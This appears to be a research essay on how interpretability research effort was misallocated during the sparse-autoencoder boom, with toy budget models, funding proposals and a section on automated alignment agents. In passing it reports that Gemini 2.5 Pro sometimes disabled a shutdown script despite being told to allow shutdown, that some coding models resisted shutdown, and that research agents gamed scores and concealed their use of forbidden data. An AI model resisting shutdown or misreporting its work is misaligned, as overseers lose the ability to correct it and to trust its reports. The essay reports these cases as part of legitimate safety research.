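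A few people could have run such comparisons without slowing the scaling, and some researchers were already working on better tests. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, for example, proposed comparing SAEs with dictionaries built using known, labelled concepts for a specific task. It is therefore harder to argue that nobody had thought of suitable tests, but the field also hadn't completely ignored the problem.

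The decision to continue after the warnings of 2024 is the hardest to judge. Most of the warnings were that nobody had shown SAEs to be useful, which is a reason to test them rather than stop. Results from the few early studies of practical tasks were mixed, so it was reasonable to continue long enough to get an answer. Google DeepMind's team handled this fairly well in the end. Nanda (2024) reviewed the evidence and the method's biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop talk that December. Three months later the team published results that counted against its own large investment.

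Researchers who spent the second half of 2024 lowering reconstruction error had a much weaker case for their work. By then it was publicly known that an SAE could score well on reconstruction and still seriously damage the model, and that the theory behind SAEs might be wrong in ways that a better score wouldn't fix. Researchers could have seen that their measure of success was poor without knowing that SAEs would fail.

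Newcomers deserve more sympathy than the people who advised them. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he mentored. A student who joined in the autumn of 2024 could reasonably trust an experienced mentor about which questions were worth asking. Mentors and team leaders were better placed to know that many people were already improving SAEs and very few were comparing them with anything else.

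## How the same effort could have been better allocated

Nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 which methods would work, so a better allocation would have had to spread people and tests sensibly across the methods, rather than move everyone from SAEs to whatever later worked. An invented budget gives some idea of how much this could have gained and which assumptions the gain depends on.

### Splitting a budget

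Suppose a field has 100 person-years to divide among three approaches. Progress on them has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and returns diminish, so that every doubling of the effort on an approach adds the same amount of value. The total is

0.5 ln(x₁) + 0.3 ln(x₂) + 0.2 ln(x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the person-years on each approach. One more person-year adds roughly the approach's weight divided by the effort already there. The best split makes these ratios equal, which happens at 50, 30 and 20.

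A boom might instead produce a split of 80, 10 and 10. Compared with the best split, the total changes by

0.5 ln(80/50) + 0.3 ln(10/30) + 0.2 ln(10/20) = −0.233

Multiplying the whole budget by f adds ln(f) to the total, so the boom's 100 person-years achieve as much as about 79 well-split ones (e^(−0.233) ≈ 0.79). The boom matches a well-split budget only if it attracts about 26% more effort.

With 26% more effort, about 101 person-years would go to the popular approach. The boom therefore breaks even if roughly a quarter of the people on that approach would otherwise have done no alignment research. In the earlier illustration of displaced effort, this share was 40% for SAEs, which would be enough. But newcomers are usually less productive at first, and once the field had attracted them, it could do better still by spreading them across approaches.

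| Split of 100 person-years | Worth in well-split person-years |
|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 (best) | 100 |
| Equal thirds | 93 |
| 70, 15, 15 | 91 |
| 80, 10, 10 (boom) | 79 |
| 20, 30, 50 (planner has the weights backwards) | 76 |

Nobody knows the real weights, but a planner who splits the budget equally loses only 7%. A planner who acts on weights that are backwards does slightly worse than the boom. The case for spreading effort therefore doesn't depend on anyone being able to predict which methods will succeed.

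The 50-30-20 split is best only if returns diminish. Suppose only one of the approaches can work, and the weights are the chances that each is the one. If the value of the winner grows with the logarithm of the effort on it, the average payoff follows the same formula, and 50, 30 and 20 is still best. If the value grows in proportion to effort, the planner should put everyone on the first approach, which gives an average of 50 units, compared with 45 for the boom split and 38 for the 50-30-20 split. I think diminishing returns are the better assumption for most of the work on SAEs, because researchers on one method tend to overlap.

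The logarithm probably exaggerates the harm because it makes an approach with nobody working on it infinitely bad. If we replace ln(x) with ln(1 + x/10), which avoids this, the boom is equivalent to about 89 well-split person-years.

A minimum team size also favours concentration. If x person-years on an approach produce its weight times ln(x/15), and nothing when x is below 15, the planner should drop the third approach and give 62.5 person-years to the first and 37.5 to the second. The boom does worse than putting everyone on one approach, because 20 of its person-years go to two teams too small to produce anything. If the minimum is 25, everyone should work on the first approach. A first look at an alignment method seems to need a smaller team than that, since the decisive tests of SAEs had four to eight authors each, though training SAEs for a whole family of models took more people.

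How much the field lost through the share of effort it gave SAEs depends mainly on the share they deserved. If they took up half of mechanistic interpretability, as one outsider guessed, and deserved half, there was no loss. If they deserved a fifth, then by the logarithmic formula the field's effort was worth about 82% of what it could have been. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than critics suggest when they treat all the work on SAEs as wasted.

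### Getting a real test earlier

The best-supported change would have been to compare SAEs with strong baselines on proxy tasks from the start. The four main experiments of early 2025 took roughly 8 person-years by a generous estimate. If 50 to 100 people were working on SAEs, a tenth of their time would have been enough to run a similar set in one to two years, and no one would have had to stop building better SAEs.

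A proxy task is useful only if success on it would make people more confident about the real goal. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how someone could succeed at a task without making progress on the goal, and replacing the task when that happens.

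It also recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything complicated. One of the team's own projects involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team began by reading the model's written reasoning, although the behaviour seemed to call for studying its internal activity. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

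An early comparison can be unfair to a young method. Diffusion models would have lost to GANs for years, and a field that dropped every method that lost its first comparison would have dropped them. The result should therefore influence how many people join, while a small group continues if it can say what the method still lacks. Another danger is that people judge research by its score instead of its goal, so researchers who learn how a model works without beating a baseline may seem to have achieved nothing. Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can also test understanding, and can be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do, then making the change.

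The strength of a baseline depends on the effort people put into it, and those who invent a method have little reason to strengthen its rivals. Funders could pay someone else to try to refute the method. Suppose an attempt takes 5 person-years, and a decisive negative result would free 50 people six months sooner, saving 25 person-years. On average, the attempt saves at least as much time as it takes if it has at least a 20% chance of producing such a result, even if we ignore the value of learning that the method survived.

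People paid to refute a method might test it badly, just as its supporters might test the baselines badly. Paying testers the same amount whatever they find would help, as would letting the method's supporters comment on the design before the test begins. These steps might have prevented some of the argument over whether detecting harmful requests was a fair test of SAEs. They wouldn't guarantee that anyone acts on the result, as the research on editing facts shows.

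### Limiting how long a method runs on hope

Google DeepMind's team allows free exploration for a set period, then tries to show on some objective task that the idea has produced something true and useful. In Nanda's words, the team aims for "the aggressive two weeks". If researchers want to continue without such a task, the team advises one time-limited extension.

A made-up example shows how two-week trials could find more good ideas than six-month trials, even if they miss half of the good ideas they test. Suppose 10% of ideas are good, and within two weeks half of the good ones show promise, as do 10% of the bad ones. A year of two-week trials would cover 26 ideas and turn up an average of 1.3 good ones, along with 2.3 bad ones that need further checking. Giving every idea six months would cover only two ideas a year, of which about 0.2 would be good on average.

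But if good ideas take longer than two weeks to look any better than bad ones, the trials yield about 0.3 good ideas and 2.3 bad ones, and the rule is nearly useless. In 2023, nobody could have trained and evaluated SAEs on a large model in two weeks. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the limit should be longer for research such as developing new architectures. For SAEs, I'd guess six months would have been a reasonable limit, which would have meant asking for a result on a practical task by spring 2024.

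Funding in stages applies the same idea to larger projects. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working and a full programme takes 50 person-years. The funder first pays for 10 person-years, ending in a test that 80% of working methods and 20% of failing ones pass. If it continues only when the method passes, it does so 32% of the time and funds 22.8 person-years on average. The chance of success falls from 20% to 16%, because the test sometimes rejects a method that works. But the funder can use the saved person-years on other methods, so every 50 person-years produce an average of 0.35 successes, compared with 0.2 without stages.

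The gain from staged grants depends on the test used at each stage. If funders had asked for lower reconstruction error, SAEs would have passed every stage in 2024. Staged grants can also drive out researchers who explore unfamiliar topics, as in simulations by Jin and colleagues, where these researchers ran out of money. Funders could reduce this problem by making only the method's funding depend on the test, so that a researcher whose method fails keeps a salary and moves to another method.

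### Reserving effort for rivals

In the budget example, moving 10 of the 80 person-years to the two neglected approaches raises the boom's value from 79 to 91. Moving another 10 raises it to 97. A fairly small reserve can recover most of the loss because the first few people on a neglected approach add more than the last few on a crowded one.

The history of research on individual neurons is a good argument for such a reserve. Much of the field, including Cammarata, gave up on studying them because of evidence that Cammarata now thinks they misread. When the people who know a method best share a mistake about it, asking more experts doesn't help much. Paying a few people to keep working on the rejected method might help, for the same reason that stubborn researchers helped the groups in Zollman's simulations.

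Funders still have to decide which rivals deserve the money. The example has only two, but a real field could have twenty, and 20 person-years would then fund one researcher for a year on each. Reserved money also attracts weak proposals that have little merit beyond being different from the popular method. Funders could limit the reserve to methods that would be valuable if the popular method's central assumption were wrong. In 2024 that would have favoured methods that analyse neurons, which SAE researchers had set aside because they believed in superposition.

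### Whether planning drives out discovery

Some researchers think that rules like these would make the field worse. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, criticised the Google DeepMind team's retrospective for emphasising impact, comparative advantage and work that pays off within ten years. Ngo thinks that curiosity and a wish to find deep truths often drive the most important scientific work, and that it's nearly impossible to say in advance how such work will be useful. Before inventing mechanics, Newton could hardly have predicted how it would change the world. Ngo worries that a generation of alignment researchers has settled for small reductions in risk and no longer aims to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem.

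Google DeepMind's team had already discussed a version of this objection in its retrospective. The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and says its members disagree about how much priority to give it. It calls this an explore-exploit question. A researcher can persist with a difficult idea for months and either succeed or waste the time, and it is hard to know which ideas deserve persistence. The team wants some of the field to do curiosity-driven science, but expects too many people to choose it because they enjoy it.

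Others in the discussion disagreed with Ngo about what alignment needs. One thought that most progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who believes such improvements can be enough should usually prefer them. Another pointed out that curiosity was also a main cause of rapid AI progress, and therefore of the dangers that alignment researchers are trying to reduce.

The record of past work can't easily settle this. If each person-year of curiosity-driven research has a 0.5% chance of a breakthrough worth 1,000 units, it is worth 5 units on average, which is better than a person-year of practical work that reliably produces 3. Yet after 50 person-years there would still be a 78% chance of no breakthrough, in which case the practical work would look better to almost everyone. Ngo could therefore be right even if the last few years of ambitious interpretability were disappointing. But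 someone whose approach has no chance of success could make the same argument.

I think Ngo's objection is a weak defence of the SAE boom, because researchers following their own curiosity would probably have looked in many directions instead of spending a year lowering the same error. The objection is a better argument against applying two-week limits and proxy tasks to everyone, including the people a reserve is supposed to protect.

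Ngo's later *What just happened?* argues more broadly against reasoning from impact, because it makes rationalisation easy. The future could go so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred work helps. Ngo remembers a colleague at OpenAI presenting WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet, as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT was built largely on WebGPT's code, and its launch brought billions of dollars into AI development. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's effect, but Ngo doubts this.

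The budget formulas assume that more work on any approach does some good, but adding people to a method that mainly speeds up dangerous AI could do more harm than good, and spreading effort across more approaches wouldn't fix that. Ngo isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. But a funder who asks every applicant for a story about impact should expect convincing stories for almost anything, which is another reason to prefer tests that an approach can fail.

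Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic takes an approach between these positions. It starts from an interesting question, such as why a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, then tries features, probes, steering and anything else until the answer becomes clear. According to the Google DeepMind team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team thinks his group is unusually successful at exploratory work, but doubts that many other researchers could safely relax the rules as much. That may be right, but it is hard to apply in practice because researchers with poor judgement rarely know they have it. A funder could give more freedom to people whose earlier explorations had passed a final check, and start newcomers with tighter limits.

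### A new concentration on near-term work

The two best-known interpretability teams have now turned toward practical safety problems. Lindsey says Anthropic's team changed partly because recent incidents need investigating and partly because models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

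These are good reasons, and they apply to both companies, so the similar decisions don't show that one team copied the other. The new work is also less tied to one method than the SAE boom was. Near-term safety is a set of problems, so a team can replace steering with probes, or either with natural language autoencoders, when a method does badly. Anthropic's list still includes basic research on how models think and generalise.

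Both teams could still be making the same mistake. They now use current models to decide which problems matter, and they have moved away from trying to fully explain a network just as some evidence suggests this may be easier than they thought. Most of the encouraging results on neurons came out in October and November 2026, while Lindsey describes a shift over the past year, so the new priorities may give those results too little weight. Some people at Goodfire, in universities and in Anthropic's own fellowship programme are still working towards full explanations, but few have the big teams' computing power or access to unpublished models.

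In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team argued that the next interpretability researcher should probably choose practical work, partly because too few people were doing it, though the team admitted it was hard to tell how many were working on the alternative. That reason weakens as more people follow the advice. Anthropic's team has made the same move, so I'd guess that the next independent researcher with a good idea for understanding networks more fully should now pursue it, especially if it doesn't need a company's resources. A new count of who works on what would help test this guess.

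### What automated research changes

AI agents can now do some of this testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, and trained the model for about half an hour per attempt. A shared leaderboard let them build on each other's results.

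A separate program scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

so a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The program then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on two tests and ignoring a third.

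The top method for every failure also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. SAE researchers who relied on reconstruction error had a similar problem.

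Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which there were human ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the automated winner was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised its score. But agents are useful largely because they can make that many attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the hardware for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

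At those prices, funders could test every new alignment method against tuned baselines on dozens of tasks within weeks of its publication. They could also give many more neglected methods a first trial, since a method that will probably fail is more often worth testing when the test is cheap. Someone would need to check for cheating, which Chen and colleagues detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others concealed that they had used forbidden data.

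The experiment worked because people had already built good benchmarks for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues contrast this with problems such as finding out what a model knows, where success is hard to measure. The disputes over SAEs and CCS were largely about such problems. Cheap agents could create a new concentration of effort if researchers choose failures that agents can score and neglect the rest.

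People may still be needed to set research directions, even though starting agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. Each idea was for fixing a failure that people had already chosen and defined. Deciding which problems and methods deserve years of work is a different skill, and models seem much worse at it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on only 92 pairs. Other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

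A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent too little time on each proposal, about ten minutes by the commenter's estimate, and that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Better conditions might raise the models' scores.

Models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing power a model's experiments needed to match the best human expert on eight research tasks. A model that needed half as much as the expert had a multiplier of two. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. So agents may soon be excellent at testing a method but still give poor advice about which method to test.

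*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that AI models wouldn't be much help in finding neglected methods. It had six models write over 90,000 proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, then compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The models picked the right tasks but rarely proposed the concrete approaches people went on to use. Human experts, who didn't know which proposals came from models, gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. These proposals therefore looked more like weak directions than missed opportunities.

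Both tests reward agreement with what researchers already prefer or go on to do. This flaw matters for method booms because, in early 2024, a model that matched the field's taste perfectly might have recommended more work on SAEs. A better test would ask models and people to predict which methods will beat a strong baseline two years later. Until someone has a good record at that, funders should probably use the cheap agents to give many methods a roughly equal first trial. In the budget example, an equal split lost only 7% and didn't require knowing which approach was best.
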